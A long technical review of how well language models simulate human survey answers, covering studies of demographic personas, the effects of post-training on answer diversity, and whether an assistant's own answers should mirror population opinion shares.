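To find out how much of the total score is noise, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored both the models and groups of 100 other real employees against the actual answers of the 100 employees being simulated. The real groups scored 0.79 on average. Eight language models scored higher, the best at 0.84, so the total score can't be used to tell which model is most like real people. The measure of answer shares did separate real people from models, with real people scoring 0.99 and no language model scoring above 0.90.

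### Demographic profiles against a lookup table

Chen and colleagues used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They gave four models a short demographic profile of each respondent. They used one prompt to request the person's answer and another to request a probability for each option.

The main baseline was a lookup table built from other respondents' real answers. It gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics, or among a broader group if too few people match. The table below shows how often the models' single answers exactly matched the respondents', and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and human answer shares for both prompts.

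| Survey and model | Exact matches | Lookup table's exact matches | Divergence, single answers | Divergence, stated distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.9% | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| US: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| US: Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 58.9% | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| US: Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.9% | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| World: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% | 0.382 | 0.046 |
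| World: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 38.8% | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| World: Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 38.8% | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| World: Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 38.8% | 0.293 | 0.046 |

The stated distributions matched the groups much better than the single answers did. Chen and colleagues describe the American results as "essentially the human distribution", which is too generous because a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with a fairly even split.

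No language model beat the strongest baseline at predicting individuals. On the American questions, a logistic regression on demographics was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the best language model with either prompt. Unlike the language models, the baselines had real answers to the same questions. A company with such data therefore has little reason to ask one of these models about individuals, but the comparison doesn't settle what the company should do about a question nobody has answered.

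The single answers came from runs at temperature 1, but random sampling can't explain much of the gap for the two Claude models. On the American survey, a second run changed 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's, while reversing the order of the options changed about 10% for both.

The failure on the international survey looks smaller under proper scoring rules, which Chen and colleagues applied to the stated distributions. Sonnet's most probable answer was right 11 percentage points less often than the lookup table's. But its log score was 1.88 against the table's 1.85, so it typically gave the true answer only about 3% less probability than the table did. The gap was larger by the Brier score, at 0.81 to 0.74. Sonnet's probabilities therefore contained more information about individuals than its accuracy suggests.

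Invalid answers also affected measured accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B failed to return a usable distribution in 85% of cases on the international survey. Its most probable answer was right 18% of the time when Chen and colleagues counted only the usable responses, and 3% when they counted the unusable ones as wrong.

### Exaggerated groups and wrong decisions

Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly a person's group predicts their answer, using η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in answers that lies between groups. Among real Americans, political views explained about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% in confidence in banks. In the models' answers, they explained 60–69% for gender roles and up to 67% for confidence in banks.

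To see how this could harm a company, they simulated the common marketing task of finding the demographic group most likely to hold a certain view. The table shows the results for Sonnet's single answers.

| Measure | US survey | International survey |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between the highest and lowest group, relative to the human gap | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Cases in which the model picks the wrong group as the highest | 50% | 72% |

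A difference between groups counted as spurious if it was at most 10 percentage points among people but at least 25 among simulated people. On the international survey, this happened in 28% of cases for Sonnet and up to 41% for other models.

Some of the exaggeration comes from using a single answer for each person. Suppose that 55% of one neighborhood wants the pool and 45% of another does. Even a model that estimated these shares perfectly would answer yes for everyone in the first neighborhood and no for everyone in the second if asked for its best guess about each resident. The gap would grow from 10 points to 100, and η² would rise from 1% to 100%. The lookup table's best guesses would exaggerate differences in the same way.

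Sampling noise adds to the problem, because the human figures come from thousands of respondents and the models' from about 100 per question. If 100 real people were divided into seven political categories, the share holding a view would typically differ by about 35 points between the highest and lowest categories, even if exactly half of each category in the whole population held it. That exceeds the 25-point threshold for a spurious difference. η² would also average about 6% for answers unrelated to politics. Chen and colleagues report a median excess of 3 to 10 percentage points for the American survey, depending on the model and prompt. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking against a second human sample of the same size, which would show how many wrong decisions a small survey of real people would have caused.

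Neither effect makes the exaggeration disappear. Noise can't produce an η² of 67%. Suchecki and Florès also found too much variance between profiles when they compared it with the total variance in human answers, and missing variety within groups doesn't inflate that comparison. In one of Chen and colleagues' clearest cases, real education groups differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for people, while Sonnet's simulated groups differed by 74. A political campaign that relied on the simulation would wrongly conclude that education deeply divides opinion on this question. But the rates of wrong decisions probably overstate how much of the error comes from what the models have learned about groups.

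### Choosing the analysis after seeing the scores

Researchers can usually make a simulation look good by choosing among the many available measures and settings. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested how much the settings matter. Cummins used data from 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. Cummins then simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information and the number of questions per prompt.

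The human scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. Among the simulations, this correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 came closest to the human value, with 0.24. The same setup gave −0.18 at temperature 1.5 and 0 at temperature 0.5.

Doing well on one measure did not reliably predict doing well on another. For the questionnaire about what people deserve, settings that ranked individuals more accurately also tended to match the spread of scores better (correlation 0.39). The questionnaire about gut feelings showed no such link. Settings that matched the spread better on one questionnaire did not reliably do so on the other.

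Random variation in the human data makes it easier to find a flattering result. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves and predicted the correlation in one half from either the other half or a simulation. The typical error was 0.24 using the other half and 0.26 using a simulation, so the average simulation did about as well as a small human sample. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one of the 252 setups predicted the correlation better than the other half did. The setup that did so most often gave the model no demographic information, so it could hardly have been simulating particular people.

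Cummins then repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' studies with newer models and 66 setups, using 500 of the survey's respondents. Cummins compared how strongly political and demographic variables were linked in the human and simulated data. The strengths of these links in Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 data had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the human data. Of the new setups, 13 produced too few usable answers to include, and the correlations for the other 53 ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. A researcher who tried only one setup could have concluded that the method works well or that it hardly works, depending on which one they chose.

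Researchers have similar freedom in choosing the readout. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, Jev would rank 27th among the 47 text-generating models if scored on its rounded averages, but 5th if scored on its most probable answers. Most of that gain came from the unreliable mediation measure.

Cummins recommends deciding in advance what the simulation is for, which measure will count and which human data to compare it with. He also recommends choosing the setup on one part of the human data and testing it on another. When Cummins tried this with the 85 people, the setup chosen on the first half missed the correlation there by 0.003, but missed it by 0.38 in the second half. With the 500 respondents, the chosen setup scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The larger sample probably explains why the second choice held up better, so a researcher needs a fair amount of human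 data just to choose a simulation.

Researchers can also report every setup they tried. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* does this in an experiment on political attitudes, giving results for all six models and all three kinds of persona instead of selecting the best after seeing the scores. An untested setup may produce a better digital twin, but readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of model and persona.

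## How does training favor one standard over the other?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which rewards probabilities that match real frequencies. They then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training, most of which rewards settling on one good answer.

### What predicting text teaches

At each step of the first stage, the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is the log score, a proper scoring rule. Suppose a question about a swimming pool appears many times in the training text, followed by "yes" in 60% of cases and "no" in 40%. A model that gives yes a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67. At 90% the loss is 0.98, and at 99% it is 1.85, because every "no" becomes very costly. In general, with true shares p and model probabilities q,

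average loss = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q).

Training can't change the first term. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when q equals p. An ideal base model would therefore be calibrated, and answers sampled from it would appear in the same proportions as in the training text. It would meet both standards for text, but not for people.

A resident who writes a hundred posts about the pool counts a hundred times in the training text, and residents who never write are left out. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) adds that text rarely links an opinion to its author's group, and that some groups write far more text than others. Pollsters design and weight their surveys to avoid this imbalance. The words after a question may also come from a quiz or a novel instead of a survey.

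Base models are poor simulators without further training. Suh and colleagues compared the Llama 2 7B base model's probabilities with the answers of 22 American groups. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.173, barely better than the 0.178 from giving every option the same probability. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found that base models put only about half their probability on valid answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also reports many invalid answers from base models. Instruction-tuned models gave usable answers, but those answers varied less than people's.

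### What rewards do to the probabilities

Now suppose a developer rewards the model with 1 point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen resident. If the model says yes with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when the model always says yes. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, give this as the reason why rewards for exact matches push a model toward the most common answer.

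Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best new probability of an answer is then proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model says yes 60% of the time, β is 0.1, and yes earns 0.2 more reward than no, the probability of yes rises to about 92%. The penalty slows the move toward a single answer but doesn't prevent it.

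In ordinary post-training, people or programs judge which reply is more helpful or whether a solution is correct, and survey answers aren't rewarded. But the same arithmetic applies to any reward, so a kind of answer that consistently earns slightly more reward than others can become much more likely.

Rewards are not the only cause. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through post-training, from the base model to the finished assistant, Tulu 3. Ziaei gave each version descriptions of people from twelve countries, including their religion and general values, and had it answer six World Values Survey questions as those people.

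| Version | Exact matches | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After training on example replies | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After training on preferences between replies | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Half of the spread disappeared in the first step, training on example replies, which involves no reward. This step normally uses the same log loss as training on text. Log loss makes a model match its training data, so if the examples contain one good reply per request, a calibrated model learns to give that reply nearly every time.

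An experiment by Sorensen and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained base models with log loss on tasks that test knowledge and skills, and the models' answer shares moved further from the target shares (the Jensen–Shannon divergence rose from 0.083 to 0.111). The same amount of training on data with many valid answers left the divergence almost unchanged, at 0.086.

Ziaei took each model's most probable answer, so the ratios in the table measure only differences between profiles. A low ratio can mean that a model's best guesses are good, but here accuracy hardly improved. The base model isn't a good simulator either, since its answers varied more than people's and its average error was larger than the later versions'.

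### Questions on which people agree or differ

The largest comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices, and tests 45 models on how well they predict a group's answer shares. The score is

100 × (1 − model's total variation distance / uniform guess's distance),

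so 0 is no better than giving each option equal probability and 100 is perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with 40.8. The best base model scored 15.9, and ten models scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly split. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with broad agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94 across groups of questions). It turned into a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. The pool question, with its 60–40 split, has an entropy of 0.97, so a base model would probably do better on it.

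Part of this pattern may come from the method, because Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The base models also scored close to a uniform guess overall, and a uniform guess does well on evenly split questions. Their advantage on those questions therefore doesn't show that they represent the disagreement correctly.

Hu and colleagues also estimated that the narrower answers caused by instruction tuning lowered scores by 1.7 points, while its other effects, probably mainly better instruction following, raised them by 6.5. Tuning therefore helped on balance. Centaur, the Llama model trained on psychology experiments, improved while keeping the base model's varied answers, but it scored only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the instruction-tuned Llama.

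Hu and colleagues explain the narrowing by pointing out that the two kinds of training minimize KL divergence in opposite directions. Text prediction minimizes Σ p log(p/q), which becomes very large if the model leaves out an answer that people give. Reinforcement learning with a penalty minimizes Σ q log(q/t), where t is the target that the reward defines, and this quantity rises only slightly if the model omits some answers. But direction can't be the whole explanation, since both quantities are zero only when the model matches its target exactly. The reward also makes the target narrower than the population, as in the example where 60% became 92%.

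Post-training can also discourage particular answers. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suspect that models avoid such answers because they conflict with the aims of safety training.

### The same answers, two losses

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of the conflict because it trains the same models on the same human answers with two different losses. The paper introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments on representative samples of Americans. The dataset also includes each person's demographics and what they read before answering. The paper trains the models on 170 of the experiments and tests them on predicting the answers in the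 other 40.

*Supervised fine-tuning* used the log loss to train the model to give a high probability to each person's actual answer. For *preference training*, the researchers paired each person's answer with a different answer someone else gave to the same question, then trained the model to prefer the person's own answer.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 70.3% | 0.219 |
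| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 69.1% | 0.153 |
| Llama 3 8B, preferences | 72.6% | 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no extra training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, supervised | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, preferences | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Uniform guess | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Human answers, resampled | – | 0.125 |

Supervised fine-tuning matched the distribution of answers best, but it made predictions of individual answers less accurate. Preference training predicted individual answers most accurately and also improved the match to the distribution. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and they matched the distribution no better than a uniform guess.

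The pool town example shows why the losses lead to different results. If nothing distinguishes the residents, the log loss is lowest when the model assigns "yes" a probability of 60%, its true share.

For one pair of answers, the preference loss is

−log σ(β × [log(F′(a)/F(a)) − log(F′(b)/F(b))]),

where a is the person's real answer and b the other one. F gives the model's probabilities before training and F′ those after it. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If each resident is the first person in one pair, yes is the preferred answer in 60% of pairs. The average loss is then lowest when

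new odds of yes = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds grow by a factor of about 58, so a model that started at 50% would end at 98%. Kolluri and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate, so their model may not have moved that far. But the loss still pushes it to exaggerate whichever answer is more typical of a description, which improves its best guess but makes its distribution of answers less accurate.

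The measured spread of answers fits this account. The supervised Llama model had a spread ratio of 1.02, while GPT-4o, which was not trained on these data, had a ratio of 0.80.

The test compares distribution matching with point prediction, not with calibrated prediction. Kolluri and colleagues scored one sampled answer per person by its distance from the real one, which penalizes random draws. In 30% of the 40 test experiments, always choosing the middle of the scale was more accurate than drawing from the true distribution. The supervised model might have matched or beaten the preference-trained model if the researchers had used the median of its predicted distribution for each person. They would also have needed a proper scoring rule to find out which training produced better forecasts.

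The conflict also disappeared when the training data were more relevant. In another test, Llama 3 8B was trained on three-quarters of the conditions in each experiment and predicted the rest. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.2% and cut the distance from 0.219 to 0.077. Preference training reached only 71.2% accuracy and a distance of 0.208. The supervised model had probably been trained on the same question under other conditions, and this much better information improved both measures.

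### Training on answer shares

Researchers can also train a model directly on a group's percentages, as Suh et al. and Cao et al. did by minimizing the KL divergence between the human shares and the model's token probabilities for the answer options. Training on individual answers with log loss has the same ideal result. Training only on each group's most common answer would instead teach the model to predict that answer alone.

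Suh and colleagues assembled SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions that shows what share of people in each of 22 American groups chose each answer. They trained four base models on polls by the Pew Research Center, then tested them on new topics and on a survey by a different organization.

| Prediction of answers on new topics | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 |
| Llama 2 7B before training | 0.173 |
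| Llama 2 7B after training | 0.106 |
| Llama 3 70B before training | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B after training | 0.094 |
| Human answers, resampled | 0.031 |

Age groups were not in the training data, but the improvement for them was about as large as for groups that were. A quarter of the data produced around three-quarters of the gain. From this trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that even 25 times as much data would only reduce the distance to about 0.07.

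They also tested an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on text from different communities. It improved on ordinary prompting at naming a group's most common answer, with 44% correct compared with 27%. But the distance between its predicted shares and the groups' actual shares was 0.285, much worse than a uniform guess.

Cao and colleagues' results suggest that training on shares can reverse the narrowing. They used country-level results from the World Values Survey and measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Before this training, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.765 and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.613. Afterwards they scored 0.812 and 0.823, so the instruction-tuned model had not permanently lost the ability to give varied answers. It also predicted the majority's answer correctly more often.

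Much of the gain came from learning how people in general answer such questions. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the trained instruction-tuned model still scored 0.786, so more than four-fifths of its improvement didn't depend on the right country. Predictions were worse for new questions than for new countries, and they still differed too little from country to country. Suh and colleagues had more success with groups inside the United States. Their model's predictions got worse when the prompt named the wrong education level, and they got worse still as that level moved further from the right one.

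### Spectrum Tuning

SubPOP trains a model for one task. Sorensen and colleagues wanted a more general alternative to instruction tuning, with three aims:

- *Steerability*: the model should adjust its probabilities to new information in the prompt, such as a person's earlier answers.
- *Coverage*: it should be able to produce the whole range of valid answers.
- *Distributional alignment*: it should give each answer as often as the target distribution does.

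Their training data come from more than 40 sources and include people's opinions, poems and random numbers. Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by several answers from the same person or process in random order. Training minimizes log loss on the answers alone. For the first answer, the model can use only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones to sharpen its forecast.

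The researchers applied the method to three base models. The table shows results for one of them, Gemma 3 12B, on data it had not trained on. The first three measures evaluate predictions of individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, given some of their other answers. The last is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from countries' answer shares in GlobalOpinionQA.

| Version | Accuracy | Log score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Divergence from shares |
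|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 | 0.094 |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 | 0.270 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 | 0.077 |

Instruction tuning hardly changed accuracy but made the probabilities much worse. The base model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 22%, while the instruction-tuned model gave it less than 2%. Spectrum Tuning improved both calibrated prediction and the match to the population, as expected in theory for a method that trains on varied human answers with a proper scoring rule.

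Across the three models and seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning matched answer shares better than the base model in 10 of 21 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. It also raised the probability given to valid answers from about half to over 90%. The comparison with instruction-tuned models is less fair, because Sorensen and colleagues used token probabilities, and instruction-tuned models usually do better when they write out percentages.

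Spectrum-tuned models are less suited to being assistants than instruction-tuned ones. They were about as good as base models on tests of general ability, but worse than instruction-tuned models, and they often failed to follow precise requests, such as to answer in five words.

### Side effects

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, examined what else changes when a model learns what share of people give each answer. Jo trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small instruction-tuned model, one on opinion polls and the other on the game show *Family Feud*. Contestants on the show guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read."

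Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance on new poll questions from 0.22 to 0.13, while adjusting the temperature without training reduced it only to 0.17. Training on polls about one topic nearly always improved predictions on others, especially related ones. For example, training on questions about COVID-19 improved predictions on questions about trust in institutions. The open-ended game show questions were harder, and the total variation distance on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67.

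The side effects differed between the two copies. The copy trained on polls got worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, perhaps because it had learned to spread its probability over the letters A to D even when only one answer was right. The *Family Feud* copy improved on the same test but lost much of its creative ability. It left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines, though its jokes became more varied. Its training answers were only a few words long, so it had probably learned to stop early. These problems may come from the data's format rather than from learning human proportions, and a larger model might handle them better.

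### Rewards and reasoning

Many recent models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, and this training rewards correct answers. It could help a model work out what one person would say, but it could also make the model's simulated population more uniform, while real people's survey answers vary.

Ma and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 4B on polls by the Pew Research Center. They rewarded one version only for matching each person's answer. For another, they added a second reward, equal to the share of people in a demographic group who gave an answer minus the model's recent share for that answer. If 60% of parents say yes but the model has them say yes 80% of the time, the added reward is −0.2 for each further yes and +0.2 for each no. The table also includes a version trained on shares with KL divergence, and a simulation that draws everyone's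 answers from the same overall shares.

| Training | Exact matches | Divergence from group shares | Correlation with real group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| KL divergence on shares | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Reward for accuracy | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| Reward for accuracy and shares | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 |
| Same shares for everyone | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 |

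The accuracy reward improved all three measures compared with no training, though some of the gain may come from an earlier round of supervised training. Adding the second reward cut the divergence by about a third without reducing accuracy. On new questions, it cut the divergence by 15%. The KL-trained version was by far the best at matching the share of people who gave each answer, but it reproduced almost none of the differences between groups correctly, much like the simulation that ignores demographics. Its exact-match score looks low partly because the test sampled its answers.

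The combined reward is still a compromise. Suppose the two rewards have equal weights and nothing distinguishes the people in a group. On a yes-or-no question, the rewards then balance when the model's share of yes answers is 2p − 0.5, where p is the human share. If 60% of the people say yes, 70% of the model's answers are yes, and if at least 75% of the people say yes, all of the model's answers are.

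A reward that refers to distributions doesn't guarantee variety either. When Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a reward for accuracy changed almost nothing, while a "distribution-shaped" reward raised exact matches from 38% to 48% but cut the spread ratio from 0.73 to 0.21.

The evidence is mixed on whether models should reason before they answer. In SimBench, more reasoning changed the scores of four models by between −1.4 and +1.2 points. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that prompts asking for explicit reasoning made simulated shoppers match real ones less well. The paper attributes this to the written reasoning committing the model to one justification, which narrows the answers. Kolluri and colleagues found the opposite for models without extra training. Asking Qwen2.5 14B to reason first cut its distance from the human distribution from 0.205 to 0.166 and left accuracy nearly unchanged. But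 when they included reasoning in the supervised training, both measures got worse on new experiments.

More capable models don't necessarily simulate populations better. In SimBench, scores rose with model size, but *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports the reverse for newer models. Three frontier models exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments more than the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did. Too little variety in a model's answers adds to this error, because researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, and halving the standard deviation doubles the reported effect.

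The same study presents Chiron, a model trained on human behavior. Chiron's average error in the distribution of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other four models. Chiron reproduced only 20 of the real effects, while the others reproduced 29 to 31. But it showed no effect in 14 cases where people had shown none, compared with only 2 to 5 for the others.

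## Should an assistant's own answers mirror the population?

Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer to a question as often as a reference population does. This is a sound standard for simulations. An assistant asked to answer as a random resident of the pool town, for example, should say yes in 60% of runs. But the standard is a poor one for most of what an assistant says in its own voice. If a user asks whether the pool is a good idea, or whether a medical claim is true, it is less obvious why residents' opinions should decide the answer.

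### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways AI systems could serve people whose values differ. The table applies each to the question "Should our town build a swimming pool?"

| Kind | What the model does | Reply about the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers | Sets out the arguments for building it, for building a smaller one and for spending the money elsewhere |
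| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | Argues as a resident who puts low taxes first |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Says yes to 60% of users and no to 40% |

The first takes its name from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers can add restrictions, for example for safety.

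For the third kind, let G be the reference population. A model M is distributionally pluralistic if, for a given prompt x, it is as likely to give answer y as G is:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x).

Sorensen and colleagues call such a model "well-calibrated" to the population, by which they mean distribution matching, not calibrated prediction. Most of the uses they give are simulations, such as testing a survey before people take it.

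Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A model that matches the population will often give a harmful opinion if many people hold it. The developer can remove unreasonable answers first, but then the shares no longer match the population's. Somebody also has to choose the population, and it is unclear which one a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. For many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer. Randomness is also unwelcome where behavior has to be predictable, as in customer support. Finally, one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions.

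They also tested whether turning a base model into an assistant reduces distributional pluralism. On opinion questions with answers from Japan, the United States and Germany, the assistants were further from the national answer shares than their base models in all 18 comparisons. For Gemma 7B and the American answers, the Jensen–Shannon distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52. This increase makes the assistant less useful for simulating Americans, but it is a fault in the assistant's own answers only if those answers should mirror a population.

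### The case for proportional answers

The best argument for mirroring is that many people use the same model. If an assistant always gives the majority's answer, a 60–40 split among residents becomes 100–0 among its replies. Suppose one user in ten adopts whatever the assistant says and the others keep their opinion. Support for the pool then rises from 60% to 64%. If the assistant instead says yes to 60% of users and no to 40%, support stays at 60% on average. So among assistants that give each user a single answer, the one that mirrors the population doesn't push public opinion in either direction.

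Sorensen and colleagues make the related point that unfairness can increase when many decision makers use the same algorithm. For example, if every employer screened applicants with the same model, an applicant rejected by one employer could be rejected everywhere.

Variety also has value where no answer is wrong. An assistant that suggested the same name for every cat would be a nuisance, even though no single user would notice the repetition. Sorensen and colleagues mention creative work as a suitable use. Short answers are another possible use, since Overton pluralism needs room to present several views.

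### A value question: each user sees one draw

Suppose 1,000 people ask a mirroring assistant whether the town should build the pool. It tells about 600 of them yes and about 400 no. That split matches opinion in the town, but each user sees only one answer. A user who is told yes gets the same reply as from an assistant that always says yes.

The assistant will give two users opposite advice 48% of the time, and it will contradict itself equally often when one user asks twice in separate conversations. An assistant that also gives reasons would argue for the pool in some conversations and against it in others. To learn how the town is divided, a user would have to ask about 100 times, and the estimate would still typically be off by five points.

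An Overton reply gives each user the range of opinion in a single answer. It can also include the shares, for instance that about 60% of residents want the pool and that most of those who do are parents. It need not push anyone toward yes or no, so the argument about public opinion supports Overton replies at least as well as it supports mirroring.

An assistant that mirrors the population could be honest about it by disclosing that it picked its view at random from those of the residents. The reply would then be a simulation of one resident, and the user would learn more from the percentage of residents who hold each view.

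Mirroring the population makes more sense when a user wants one answer and several would do, such as a name for a cat. Even then, it isn't clear that the assistant should give each answer as often as people do. A user who asks for a film probably wants one that suits their own taste, which calls for steerable pluralism.

### A factual question: when 30% of people are wrong

Suppose 30% of the town's residents wrongly believe that antibiotics kill viruses. A mirroring assistant would tell 30% of its users the same. A calibrated assistant reports how likely the claim is to be true given the evidence, which leaves almost no doubt that it is false. The table compares three replies by their Brier loss (lower is better).

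| Reply | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Says yes or no at random, in the population's proportions | 0.60 on average |
| Gives a 70% probability that antibiotics don't kill viruses | 0.18 |
| Gives a 99% probability that they don't | 0.0002 |

The second reply uses the share of people who believe something as the probability that it is true. This is better than telling 30% of users something false, but it still makes a settled matter sound doubtful. Always siding with the majority would give the right answer here, but if 70% of the residents held the false belief, the assistant would be wrong every time.

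People's beliefs can still be evidence. If an assistant knew nothing about two cities except that 70% of people think the first is larger, it would have reason to favor the first. But the calibrated probability would depend on how often majorities of that size are correct on such questions. If they were correct 85% of the time, that probability would be 85%, not 70%.

Overton pluralism also needs care with facts, because a common error might qualify as a reasonable answer if wide agreement is enough. Sorensen and colleagues intend this kind of pluralism for questions without a single established answer, and they warn that a badly drawn window creates false balance. One remedy they suggest is to state how many people support each answer or how certain it is. A user may need both, because an answer that 30% of people believe can still be almost certainly false.

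### "What do people think?" and "What is true?"

Much of the conflict disappears once the assistant works out which question the user is asking.

| Request | A good reply | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Do antibiotics kill viruses?" | No, with near certainty | Medical evidence |
| "What do people in this town think about that?" | About 70% say no and 30% say yes | A survey |
| "What will my neighbor say?" | A 30% chance of yes, adjusted for what is known about the neighbor | The neighbor's answer |
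| "Answer as a resident picked at random" | Yes in 30% of runs | A survey, compared with many runs |
| "Should the town build a pool?" | Likely costs and benefits, the main arguments and who holds which view | Evidence, for the factual parts |

Only the fourth request calls for an answer that varies at random from user to user. The second is also about a distribution, but every user should get the same reply because it is a factual claim about the town. A calibrated assistant that was unsure of the figure would give a range.

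Neither standard settles whether the town should build the pool. An assistant can give a calibrated forecast of what the pool will cost or how many people will use it, but there is no agreed way to measure whether building it is the right choice. The fact that 60% want it doesn't settle the question either, although a council may decide to follow the majority.

### Proportionality as a rule for training

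In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Kim, Zhang and colleagues turn proportional representation into a method for training a model. They start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies two at a time and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Under the simplest version, if 50.1% of people prefer reply A and 49.9% prefer reply B, the model always gives A. If a few people then change their minds, it always gives B. Kim and colleagues object that this ignores nearly half the people and lets tiny changes in the data reverse the result.

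The usual penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this sudden switch. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a 50.1–49.9 split raises the odds of A by only about 4%. But the model still greatly exaggerates ordinary majorities such as 60–40, as it does in preference training on survey answers.

Kim and colleagues want a training method to satisfy four axioms, or basic requirements.

1. *Monotonicity*: if an answer moves up in people's rankings, its probability must not fall.
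2. *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must favor it.
3. *Population-proportional alignment*: if a share w of people rank an answer first, the model must give it with probability at least α × w. With α = 1, every answer gets exactly its share.
4. *Population-bounded manipulability*: if a group with share w misreports its rankings, it can't raise the probability of its favorite answer above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1. A group can therefore never get its favorite every time unless it is the whole population.

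An assistant can satisfy all four by picking a person at random and giving that person's favorite answer. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call this simple rule *random dictatorship*. It amounts to distributional pluralism applied to first choices.

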